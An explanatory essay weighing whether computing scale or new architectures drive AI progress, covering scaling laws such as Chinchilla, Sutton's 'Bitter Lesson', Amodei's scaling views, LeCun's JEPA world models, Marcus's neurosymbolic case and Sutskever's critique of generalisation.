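# Scale or Architecture: What Drives AI Progress, and What Predictable Scaling Implies for Research Strategy

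## What scale, architecture and scaling laws are

Researchers disagree about what makes AI systems more capable. On the scaling-focused view, a system's abilities depend mainly on how much computation and data went into training it, and less on its design. On the architecture-focused view, further progress, or at least progress to human-level ability, depends mainly on new designs or new ways of learning. A laboratory that accepts the scaling-focused view has reason to spend more on chips and data, while one that rejects it has reason to spend more on looking for alternatives.

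Most researchers hold some mixture of the two views. The papers that measured the benefits of scale also compared architectures, and people who work on new architectures now use scaling laws to measure the gains from their designs. Much of the argument is therefore about how much past improvement came from scale and how much future improvement can come from it.

### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

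Most of the evidence comes from language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. A model's parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and large models have billions of them. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and usually general stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

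Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations all this takes, in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a dense transformer, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the estimate that most people still use:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Reading a token takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

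In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, for example, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. They had aimed to match the compute budget of an earlier model, Gopher, which they estimated at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. The rule is rough, though. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, about 12% too low.

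Loss measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 2.0 nats (natural-log units) corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among e^2.0 ≈ 7.4 equally likely tokens. At a loss of 1.9, the number is about 6.7.

Architecture is the structure of the network, as distinct from its size and its training data. The transformer, today's standard design, lets each position in a text draw directly on earlier positions. The LSTM, an older recurrent network, reads one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. The training recipe includes the architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the choice of data and all the other settings used to turn compute into a model, but not the amount of compute.

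### The compute-optimal law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that gives loss or a benchmark score as a function of compute, parameters or data. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) surveys more than 50 studies and finds that most such formulas are power laws. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so it is tempting to extend it to training budgets that nobody has used yet.

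The version that matters most for this dispute relates loss to compute alone. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, give it in this form, with γ where g stands here:

L(C) = E + A(C/C0)^(−g)

- L(C) is the loss that a model reaches with training compute C, provided that the developer has divided C between parameters and tokens in the best way.
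- E is the irreducible loss, the floor. Text is never fully predictable, because a sentence can continue in more than one way, and even a perfect predictor would be left with this much.
- C0 is a reference budget that the researchers pick. It only fixes the units.
- A is the coefficient. Set C equal to C0 and the loss is E + A, so A is the distance above the floor at the reference budget.
- g is the exponent. It sets how fast the reducible loss, L − E, falls as compute grows.

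The exponents are small, so reducible loss falls slowly as compute grows. At g = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21%. Halving it takes 2^20 (roughly a million) times the compute.

The figure of 0.05 comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted their law without a floor. In their version E is zero and the 11% applies to the whole loss. A fit with a floor gives a larger exponent, because only the part above the floor is falling. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted size and data separately:

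L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

where a and b are fitted constants, the second term is the cost of having a finite model and the third is the cost of having finite data. Minimise this for a fixed budget C = 6ND and the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), while the best D grows as C^(α/(α+β)). Substitute these back and both terms shrink at the same rate, with g = αβ/(α+β). Their published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, imply g ≈ 0.15. Ten times the compute then removes about 29% of the reducible loss, and a hundred times roughly halves it. That sounds much better than 11%, but it is 29% of a smaller quantity, so the two exponents are not directly comparable.

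When the exponent is small, even a slight improvement in method can save a lot of compute. Suppose a new recipe lowers A by 5% and leaves E and g unchanged. A developer using the old recipe needs (1/0.95)^(1/g) times as much compute to match it, which is about 1.4 times at g = 0.15 and 2.8 times at g = 0.05. This ratio is the compute multiplier. If the new recipe changes only the coefficient, the multiplier is the same at every budget. If it raises the exponent, the multiplier grows with the budget. Chen and colleagues report architectures that raise the exponent, contrary to the usual expectation.

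All of this assumes that researchers have tuned each recipe properly. A badly tuned model has a higher loss than it could have reached, so an apparent difference between two architectures can come from their settings.

### What three studies found about size and data

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into subsets, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the model that did best on each subset. The project used roughly 50 years of GPU time.

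In all four fields, error fell as a power law in the amount of data, once there was enough data for a model to beat guessing. The exponents were mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas earlier theory predicted 0.5 or 1. Better architectures and optimizers lowered the error curve but did not make it steeper. On word prediction, LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, a rather different recurrent design, had almost exactly the same exponent, about 0.066. The best model size also grew with the amount of data, but more slowly.

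Three years later Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, varied model size, data and compute, mainly using transformers. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and their training sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss followed a power law in each of the three quantities when the other two were not limiting performance, and the compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude.

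The shape of the network, meaning its depth and width, had little effect on loss. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Because this comparison was within one architecture, it does not show that architecture in general is unimportant. In the same paper, LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but predicted later ones less accurately.

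"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that ten times the compute should be used to train a model about five times larger on only about twice as much data. "Big models may be more important than big data," the paper said. It also noted that its laws could not all hold indefinitely. With data growing so slowly, the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. The paper estimated that this would happen at around 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, give or take a factor of ten.

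Hoffmann and colleagues revisited how to divide compute between model size and training data. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, so a model twice as large should be trained on twice as many tokens. With ten times the compute, both should grow to about 3.2 times their previous size.

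They traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters and normally falls during a run. The earlier team used the same schedule length for every model, which made short runs look less effective than they could be and skewed the estimate towards larger models. The earlier models were also mostly smaller, and the best trade-off appears to shift somewhat as models grow.

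The test was Chinchilla, a model trained with the same compute budget as Gopher but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also used a different optimizer and a slightly different mix of data, but the two models were otherwise similar enough that most readers took the result as settling the matter.

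One of the three methods behind the equal-proportions finding had a fault. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 data points from a published chart and refitted the formula for L(N, D). The original fitting program had stopped too early, and its result implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with the other two methods and with the 20 used to train Chinchilla. The new fit has a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data, which put g at about 0.18. It also brings the best ratio back to around 20, so the correction strengthened the main conclusion.

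Twenty tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the ratio only gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers often train small models on far more text than this because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. The best ratio also depends on the recipe. Chen and colleagues found about 5 tokens per parameter for their standard transformer.

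### Three claims to keep apart

People who argue about scale often conflate three claims: that loss is predictable from compute, that benchmark scores are predictable from compute, and that compute is the main cause of progress. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

The claim about loss has the most direct support because the studies above measured loss. But a scaling law describes a particular recipe over the range of budgets tested, and Sengupta and colleagues conclude from their survey that such laws do not always carry over to other architectures and training strategies. A law can also fit the data well and still lead to poor choices. The 2020 curves were smooth over many orders of magnitude, but they implied models that were too large for their training data.

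A benchmark measures performance on a fixed set of test tasks, whereas loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in benchmark scores. Given the sizes and token counts of Gopher and Chinchilla, the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues predicts losses of about 2.00 and 1.97. These are values from a fitted curve, not measurements, but the predicted difference of little more than 1% went with a difference of 7.6 percentage points on MMLU.

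The gain was also uneven, with Chinchilla doing worse than Gopher on four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Kaplan and colleagues had left open whether lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks, and they warned that a smooth loss curve could hide abrupt changes in ability. Other researchers have since fitted scaling laws directly to task scores, and those laws need to be tested separately.

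A scaling law describes the effect of adding compute with a fixed recipe. The claim that compute is the main cause of progress is about history, and over the years developers have increased compute and changed their recipes at the same time. The curve for a single recipe cannot be used to determine how much each contributed. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with the same compute budget, so extra compute cannot explain the difference. A supporter of the scaling-focused view can reply that the improvement came from more data, which is a form of scale. A critic can answer that the discovery was how to divide a compute budget between model size and data, which is a matter of method.

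Loss could be perfectly predictable from compute within every recipe even if most of the progress came from moving to better recipes. It is just as possible that compute caused most of the improvement in abilities whose scores nobody forecast.

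## The case that scale drives progress

People who think compute is the main cause of progress argue from the history of the field as much as from fitted curves. They usually cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin.

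### Sutton's lesson

Sutton's explanation is that the cost of computation falls exponentially, while researchers plan as if the amount available were fixed. That amount is roughly fixed within a single project, so building in human expertise is one of the few ways to get a better result. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and a system built around expertise is often too complicated to take advantage of it. Sutton grants that researchers could both build in expertise and rely on more computation, but he thinks the two approaches compete in practice for their time and loyalty.

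He gives four examples. Most chess researchers had tried to capture what people understand about the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search with special hardware. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. Researchers first used knowledge of the game to avoid search, and succeeded only when they applied search at scale and let programs learn by playing against themselves.

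In the 1970s, DARPA, the US military research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Entries that drew on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge and used even more computation. Computer vision researchers once looked for edges or hand-designed features. Modern networks keep only convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, and a few related assumptions.

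Sutton concludes from these cases that researchers often try to build knowledge into their systems, which helps in the short term but in the long run stops helping and even holds progress back. The breakthrough, he argues, comes from an opposing approach that scales up search or learning, the two kinds of method he thinks can use any amount of computation.

Sutton's argument doesn't imply that today's architecture is good enough. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expects systems that learn from experience to supersede language models. His lesson also allows some built-in structure, since convolution is a design choice, but it doesn't specify how much. By his account, computation helped in speech recognition only when "a means was found to put it to good use". A critic of current methods can accept his whole history and still say that researchers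 have yet to find the next such means.

### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

The essayist Gwern (2020) defends a stronger claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He was responding to OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, but given a few examples in its prompt, it could do arithmetic or unscramble anagrams with no further training. Nobody had designed it to learn this way. The architecture dated from 2018, and Gwern considered it obsolete. He had expected returns to be fading by about 100 billion parameters, but the loss stayed close to the curve that earlier work had forecast.

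His "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, such as convolution or the transformer's attention mechanism, they can just train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on enough varied data. He attributes a weaker version to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In that version, researchers still have to find the right algorithms piece by piece, and compute helps them search for each piece and then enlarge it.

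Gwern explains why predicting text could lead to general ability, using figures that he says are only illustrative. Guessing at random gives a loss of 8 bits per character. A model that learns how common each letter is gets down to about 5, and one that learns spelling gets to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, its sentences start to make sense. People reach about 0.7. The remaining gap consists of rare or subtle cases, such as remembering that a character has died, or that ice cream in a freezer does not melt. Always choosing the right pronoun for a name, instead of guessing, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. So the last small reductions in loss may require most of what people call intelligence, and a model that predicted text as well as people do would have had to learn it.

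Gwern says this argument had never convinced him on its own. It explains what perfect prediction would require, but a practical training run might never get there. The necessary text might not exist, or the architecture might be unable to represent abstractions at all. GPT-3 changed his mind because none of these obstacles had appeared by the time models reached its size.

He writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the two figures are almost certainly in different units. GPT-2's loss corresponds to a choice among about 10 equally likely tokens, which is 3.3 bits or 2.3 nats. The 1.73 comes from a fitted formula that almost certainly uses nats. If it does, the loss fell by about a quarter.

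He also estimated, in an extrapolation that he called irresponsible, how much compute would bring a model to human-level prediction. The formula is

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

with C in petaflop/s-days, a unit equal to about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. GPT-3 used 3,640 of them. If people have half GPT-3's loss, about 0.86, the formula requires 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. But it has no irreducible floor. If the true floor for this kind of text is above 0.86, no amount of compute will be enough.

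Gwern thinks transformers are mainly an efficiency gain, and that older recurrent networks would probably have worked with more compute. This is compatible with his hypothesis if recurrent networks need a fixed multiple of the compute, but much less so if that multiple grows with scale. His *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) later suggested that differences between architectures disappear at scale, so that even simple networks without attention might be enough. In a later note, he concedes that such networks have remained "distinctly inferior" and that nobody uses them in practice.

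### Amodei's seven factors

Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, came to a similar view while working on speech recognition at Baidu. In Patel's 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, he recalled that a recurrent network improved consistently as he added layers, trained it for longer and gave it more data. Between 2014 and 2017 he saw the same pattern elsewhere, including in the video game Dota and in robotics. He thought robotics merely lacked data, though others considered it a counterexample. He called scaling "almost entirely an empirical fact" for which nobody had a satisfying explanation.

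He set out the view in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he dates to 2017. In Patel's 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that he still held it, and that clever new techniques matter very little beside seven factors:

1. the amount of raw compute;
2. the quantity of data;
3. the quality and distribution of the data, which has to be broad;
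4. the length of training;
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next token or earning a reward for reaching a goal;
6. normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range;
7. conditioning, which likewise keeps training numerically stable.

Only the first factor is compute itself, although longer training also uses more compute. The third, fifth, sixth and seventh belong to the training recipe. Despite its name, the hypothesis includes a good deal of method, but it holds that the useful improvements in method are few and general. It is also hard to refute, because a laboratory that hits a limit and switches to a new objective has changed the fifth factor, which the hypothesis allows.

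Amodei's own example of a breakthrough turns on data. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow range of literary text, and gains on that text did not carry over well to other kinds. Generalisation came, he says, with GPT-2 and its broad collection of web pages. (GPT-2 was also a larger model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.)

He makes the same argument about reinforcement learning. Developers began with narrow tasks such as mathematics contests and are now adding many others, and he expects general ability to follow, as it did in pretraining. He also claims that reinforcement learning scales as pretraining did. He noted that other companies have published results in which scores on contests such as the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rise by about the same number of points with each doubling of training time. He said Anthropic sees the same pattern on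 a wide variety of tasks.

Patel had objected that reinforcement learning has no publicly known scaling law like pretraining's. Amodei gave no exponents or curves in reply, so outsiders have only his word that the trend holds for the wider range of tasks. He also leads a company whose plans depend on the claim. A log-linear rise in score also differs from a power law in loss, because a score cannot exceed 100% and the rise must eventually slow.

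Patel also pressed Amodei on why models need to learn from trillions of tokens, far more words than any person encounters. Amodei agreed that this was a puzzle but guessed that it would not matter. He suggested that pretraining partly replaces evolution as well as learning, because a model starts from random numbers while a person starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped.

In 2023 Patel asked what would explain a plateau if one came. Amodei named shortages of data or compute, which he considered unlikely, and then architecture. He said an LSTM's scaling curve would have a different slope because, unlike a transformer, an LSTM cannot look far back in a text. The last possible cause he named was the training objective. Next-token prediction might give too little weight to the rare tokens that matter most in tasks such as programming, and developers would then have to turn to reinforcement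 learning.

### If language models stall

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that extrapolating current scaling is the best forecast even for someone who thinks language models will never reach human-level ability. He says past paradigms allowed scaling to continue after an older method had stopped turning compute into results. He predicts that laboratories will not risk switching while the present method works. If it stalls, he thinks they will try methods that have already been proposed, and after a few months of confusion progress will resume from where it stopped.

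He supports this with an estimate of how soon a new paradigm might come. Transformers appeared in 2017, nine years before he was writing, and he dates the start of modern deep learning to 2010. He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. He therefore expects an advance as large as the transformer in about nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three, and an advance as large as deep learning in about 16 years, with a 25% chance of one within five.

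These figures follow from one assumption, that the present is a random moment in the life of the thing in question. If it has lasted t years so far, the chance that it lasts at least s more is then

P = t/(t + s)

With t = 9, the chance that the wait for the next transformer ends within s years reaches one half at s = 9. The chance that it ends within three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25%, as Alexander says. He reports only this early end of the range, but the same formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next transformer, and more than 48 years for the next deep learning.

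Alexander's own list of landmarks shows how wide that range is. He dates the multi-layer perceptron, an early kind of neural network, to 1967. A forecaster using the rule in 1976 would have expected the next major step by about 1985, but he dates that step to 2010. The rule gave a 21% chance of a wait that long, so the result is consistent with it, but only because the rule excludes very little. The forecast also depends heavily on what counts as a paradigm. Alexander lists reasoning at answer time as a landmark of 2024, and counting from then, the expected wait is two years.

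In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander defends Lindy's law as a rule for conditions of "true ignorance" and says that a model of the underlying process is better where one exists. He also admits he does not know what his assumed distribution would mean for AI. Yet he uses what he does know to adjust his estimate of the wait for a new paradigm. Because the number of researchers is growing fast, he treats Lindy's law as an upper limit. That may be right, but the shorter estimate then comes from the growth in researchers, not from Lindy's law. The adjustment also fits poorly with his point that laboratories will not pursue alternatives while language models keep improving, since the additional researchers may mostly be working on language models.

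The claim that a successor starts where its predecessor stopped does not depend on Lindy's law, and it matters more. Alexander's second essay includes a counterexample. Airspeed records rose through three or four generations of engine, then stalled at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough economic reason to develop the next one. AI companies have much stronger reasons to continue, but a successor can take over within months only if a suitable idea already exists and works with the companies' existing hardware and data.

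### The argument as premises

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptic spells out the enthusiasts' case for language models step by step, starting with the premise that loss will keep falling as compute and data grow. To cover Sutton and Alexander as well, the argument needs five premises:

1. The compute available for training will keep growing. This is an empirical claim about engineering and money.
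2. At least one general method turns more compute and data into lower loss or higher reward without a redesign. This is empirical too, and for pretraining it is the best tested of the five.
3. Lower loss or higher reward brings broader abilities, up to human level. Researchers can check this for the models they have. The rest is conjecture, backed by the conceptual argument that perfect prediction would require understanding.
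4. In the long run, methods that depend on built-in human knowledge fall behind. This is an empirical generalisation from history.
5. If the present method stalls, another will take over near the same point and improve at a similar rate. This is a forecast based on a handful of earlier transitions.

Sutton's conclusion depends on the first, second and fourth claims. Gwern and Amodei also need the third, and they need the second to hold for methods close to today's. Alexander's fallback depends on the fifth, which has the least evidence.

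### Whether the history is selected

The fourth premise is open to objection because Sutton chose four fields in which computation succeeded, which doesn't show how often relying on computation failed. One failure Gwern describes is neural architecture search, in which a program automatically tries out many network designs. He had hoped it would turn compute into better models without human experts, but in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* he calls that work a waste of compute compared with enlarging a standard model. A defender can say that scale still succeeded, but both methods were general and used a great deal of compute, and no one could have used Sutton's lesson to tell in advance which to back.

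Wider surveys add a little evidence. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of 20 years of papers from CVPR, a major computer-vision conference, which found "a strong adherence" to the lesson's principles. However, conference papers are also a selected sample, and they follow fashion. The same article cites a comparison in reinforcement learning, where general techniques for stabilising training outperformed techniques specific to the field. That result supports using general methods, but the better techniques were improvements in method, not simply larger budgets.

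Evidence that did not depend on knowing which method would win answers the objection better. Hestness and colleagues found power laws in all four fields they tried, although deep learning already worked in those fields. GPT-3 was a costly test of a curve fitted to smaller models, and it could have failed. This evidence supports the second premise more than the fourth, because it shows that one family of methods keeps improving with scale but does not compare that family with its rivals over decades.

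Gwern also published forecasts in 2022 and later graded them himself, with mixed results. He judges that deep learning has largely taken over work on tabular data, as he predicted. He also predicted that scale would make image models resistant to deliberately misleading inputs, but now lists this as unproven. He expected continual learning to emerge by itself, and says that research supports this but nobody yet uses it in practice. Sutton's version is harder to grade because "in the long run" sets no date. If methods built on human knowledge still work better in some field, a defender can always say that the field has not yet had enough compute.

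## The case for new architectures and ways of learning

Critics of the scaling-focused view disagree about what language models lack. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants systems that predict abstract states of the world instead of words. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants neural networks combined with explicit symbols and rules. Others object more to how networks learn than to their design. Sutton wants agents that learn continually from the results of their own actions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks current training produces models that generalise much worse than people do. Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, thinks that making models bigger is no longer worthwhile and that models should keep adapting after release.

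Most researchers who argue for new approaches accept that scaling has worked so far. The news site Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, found little hard evidence that it will stop working soon. The dispute is over whether scaling is enough. Shortly before he left Meta, LeCun said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling ..." (large language models).

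### Predicting states instead of pixels

In lecture slides, LeCun (2022) asked how teenagers can learn to drive in 20 hours. By comparison, Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, according to the publication Transformer. LeCun thinks people learn most of what they need by watching the world, long before they first drive. In his view, they already have a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next and what an action will change.

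LeCun (2022) sketched a machine with a model of the world in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which he described as a vision and not a technical paper. One module estimates the current state of the world, another predicts how that state will change, and a third rates the predicted states. The machine then searches for actions that lead to a highly rated state.

The predicting module is a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A language model deals with uncertainty by giving a probability to every token on a fixed list, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video. A model that predicts every pixel also uses computation on details such as the position of each leaf on a tree, which are unpredictable and rarely matter to a plan. A JEPA instead predicts a compressed description of the scene, which can omit these details.

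Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built the best-known version, with LeCun among them. It learns from video in five steps:

1. The training program cuts a clip into small blocks, each two frames long and 16 by 16 pixels, and removes some of them.
2. An encoder turns each remaining block into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it.
3. A predictor takes these vectors, along with markers for the positions of the missing blocks, and outputs a vector for each missing block.
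4. A second encoder processes the complete clip and produces the vectors that the predictor should have output.
5. The program measures the distance between the two sets of vectors at the missing positions and adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

In symbols, training minimises

‖P(m, E(x)) − T(y)‖₁

where x is the clip with blocks missing, y is the complete clip, E is the encoder, P is the predictor, m marks the missing positions and T is the second encoder. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences.

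The predictor would get a perfect score if both encoders gave every block of every video the same vector, but the model would be useless. To prevent this, the program sets the second encoder's parameters to a running average of the first encoder's earlier parameters, rather than adjusting them directly. The targets therefore change only slowly.

The encoder learns which details to drop without anyone specifying them, because it can lower its loss by discarding whatever the predictor fails to forecast. This makes the design attractive but also risky, because details that are hard to forecast can still matter.

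### Planning with V-JEPA 2

After this first stage, the model can fill in gaps in a video but cannot take actions into account. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video from a public collection of robot recordings. It predicts the description of the next frame from the description of the scene so far, the position of the robot's arm and a proposed movement.

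To set a task for the robot, a person supplies a picture of the goal, such as a cup in a new place. The encoder converts the goal picture and the current camera view into vectors. The program runs many sequences of movements through the predictor and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The robot makes the first movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again. LeCun (2023) calls this kind of reasoning "energy minimization". The energy is low when a predicted state satisfies the objective.

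With this method, robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed unfamiliar objects. The team had collected no data in those laboratories and gave the robots no reward. Meta says most other robot models need some training data from the robot and place where they will be used. V-JEPA 2 was also tested on predicting what a person in a kitchen would do next. It scored 39.7 on a measure of how often the right answer is among a model's five best guesses, 44% higher than the previous best.

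However, people supplied the intermediate goals, so the experiment does not test LeCun's larger proposal, in which a machine breaks a distant goal into smaller and smaller steps by itself. It also provides little evidence about mathematics, programming or anything else that language models do well.

An advocate of scale can point to the model itself. Its encoder and both predictors are transformers, and scaling up raised its average accuracy on six tests of image and video recognition from 84.2% to 88.2%. Training on eleven times as many videos added 1.0 point, roughly tripling the parameters added 1.5, training for longer added 0.8, and using sharper and longer clips added the rest. Method mattered too, since in a separate comparison, more carefully choosing the training clips from one large collection of YouTube videos added 1.4 points.

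So LeCun's alternative, as built, is mainly a new training objective for familiar networks, and Amodei's list of seven factors already allows for a better objective. If it succeeds, it would be another general method that makes use of computation, the kind described in Sutton's 2019 essay. LeCun can reply that the rest of the industry has chosen the wrong objective. Vision research gives this some support. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that the JEPA approach needed substantially less computation than two rival ways of learning from unlabeled images. A decisive test would train a JEPA and a model that generates video on the same data with the same compute, then compare how well they plan.

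LeCun is now trying to take the idea much further. He launched AMI Labs in Paris in January 2026, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*. The company announced a first funding round of $1.03 billion in March, according to Sacra's *AMI Labs*. *The Billion-Dollar Bet on 'World Models'* reports that the company has set aside its first year for research and expects industrial products to take years. LeCun and collaborators at Meta and the Canadian institute Mila have also built LeWorldModel, a JEPA with only about 15 million parameters. French Tech Journal says the model plans 48 times faster than alternatives based on large pretrained models. That speed would be useful in a robot, but it doesn't show whether the approach can produce broad ability.

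At Stanford in mid-2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered LeCun. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he granted that world models matter for things like robotics but said the data clearly support continued scaling. He cited an OpenAI model that had disproved a mathematical conjecture as proof that language models can find new knowledge. He also said that language models "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks that need good judgement, and LeCun says long-range planning is an ability they lack.

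### Marcus and symbols

A symbolic program stores knowledge as explicit rules. A rule for addition works on any two numbers, whereas a neural network learns an approximation from examples. Marcus thinks that networks that learn only from examples will stay unreliable on unfamiliar cases, and that a hybrid of the two, usually called neurosymbolic AI, would do better.

Researchers have already tried rules without learning. In the 1970s, they asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. As Transformer points out, the program missed any expertise the doctors could not put into words. A hybrid system would leave that expertise to a neural network and use rules where exactness matters.

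Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* reports two of Marcus's arguments against relying on scale. Marcus calls language models "glorified memorization machines" that work because the internet contains answers to most common questions. He also says anyone could see the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-4, but detecting the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took careful measurement. This comparison is uneven because the first improvement spans three generations of models and the second spans only one.

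Marcus's case rests more on criticism than on a system of his own. The nearest thing to a test of his proposal comes from the companies he criticises, which now let language models write short programs and pass them to a Python interpreter that runs them exactly. Dubach sees this as a quiet admission that networks need symbolic help. A defender of scale can say that an ordinary transformer learned to use a tool, as people use calculators, without being redesigned. Both descriptions are accurate. Marcus is right that an exact rule-following component improves the result, but the practice gives no reason to think that the component has to be inside the network.

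### Sutton and learning from experience

Sutton still favours general methods that scale, as he did in "The Bitter Lesson". But in his 2025 interview with Patel, he complained that language models learn what a person would say in a given situation, when an agent should learn from what happens after it acts.

Developers also freeze a model's parameters when training ends. A user can put new information into the prompt, but the model keeps none of it once that text is gone. The kind of agent Sutton wants would keep learning for as long as it ran.

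Sutton and Andrew Barto described one way to do this, temporal difference learning, in the 1980s. The agent keeps a value function, V, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. After every step it corrects the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + k[r + d·V(s′) − V(s)]

Here, s is the old situation, s′ is the new one, r is any reward received on the way, d gives later rewards somewhat less weight, and k sets the size of the correction. If the new situation looks better than expected, the old one gets a higher value. A chess program can therefore learn from the loss of a piece without waiting for the end of the game.

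Proponents of scaling reply that laboratories already use reinforcement learning, and that pretraining gives it a far better starting point than random behaviour. An agent that begins with no knowledge might never produce a working program, and so never earn a reward to learn from. Sutton can answer that this training still stops when the model is released. But he has an algorithm and no general agent yet, and existing systems that learn by acting tend to be narrow. Transformer gives the example of Waymo's model, which drives but could not write a news article.

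### Sutskever's age of research

Sutskever told Patel on 25 November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this the most fundamental problem (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*; date from *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). His criticism carries unusual weight because he helped to start the age of scaling. He now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which has raised $3 billion.

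Sutskever's evidence is mostly everyday experience. A programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the programmer asks it to fix the second bug, it brings back the first. Yet the same model does well on hard tests. Sutskever suspects that developers, without quite meaning to, design their reinforcement learning tasks around the tests they want their models to pass.

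Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student, but more extreme.

Like Amodei, Sutskever thinks evolution may explain part of the gap, at least for sight and movement. He uses this to challenge LeCun's favourite example, since a teenager learning to drive already has excellent vision. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and their distant ancestors did neither. He infers that people simply have a better way of learning than models do.

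This is the strongest part of his case, although it doesn't fully rule out evolution as an explanation, since evolution could have produced general reasoning abilities that people also use for mathematics. He also mentions that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case some of the human advantage may come from compute.

He says a robust value function may be part of the answer, perhaps one that emotions help shape in people. But he adds that a value function only saves time, because developers could get the same results more slowly without one. He says he has views on the deeper principle but will not discuss them, so nobody outside SSI can test them.

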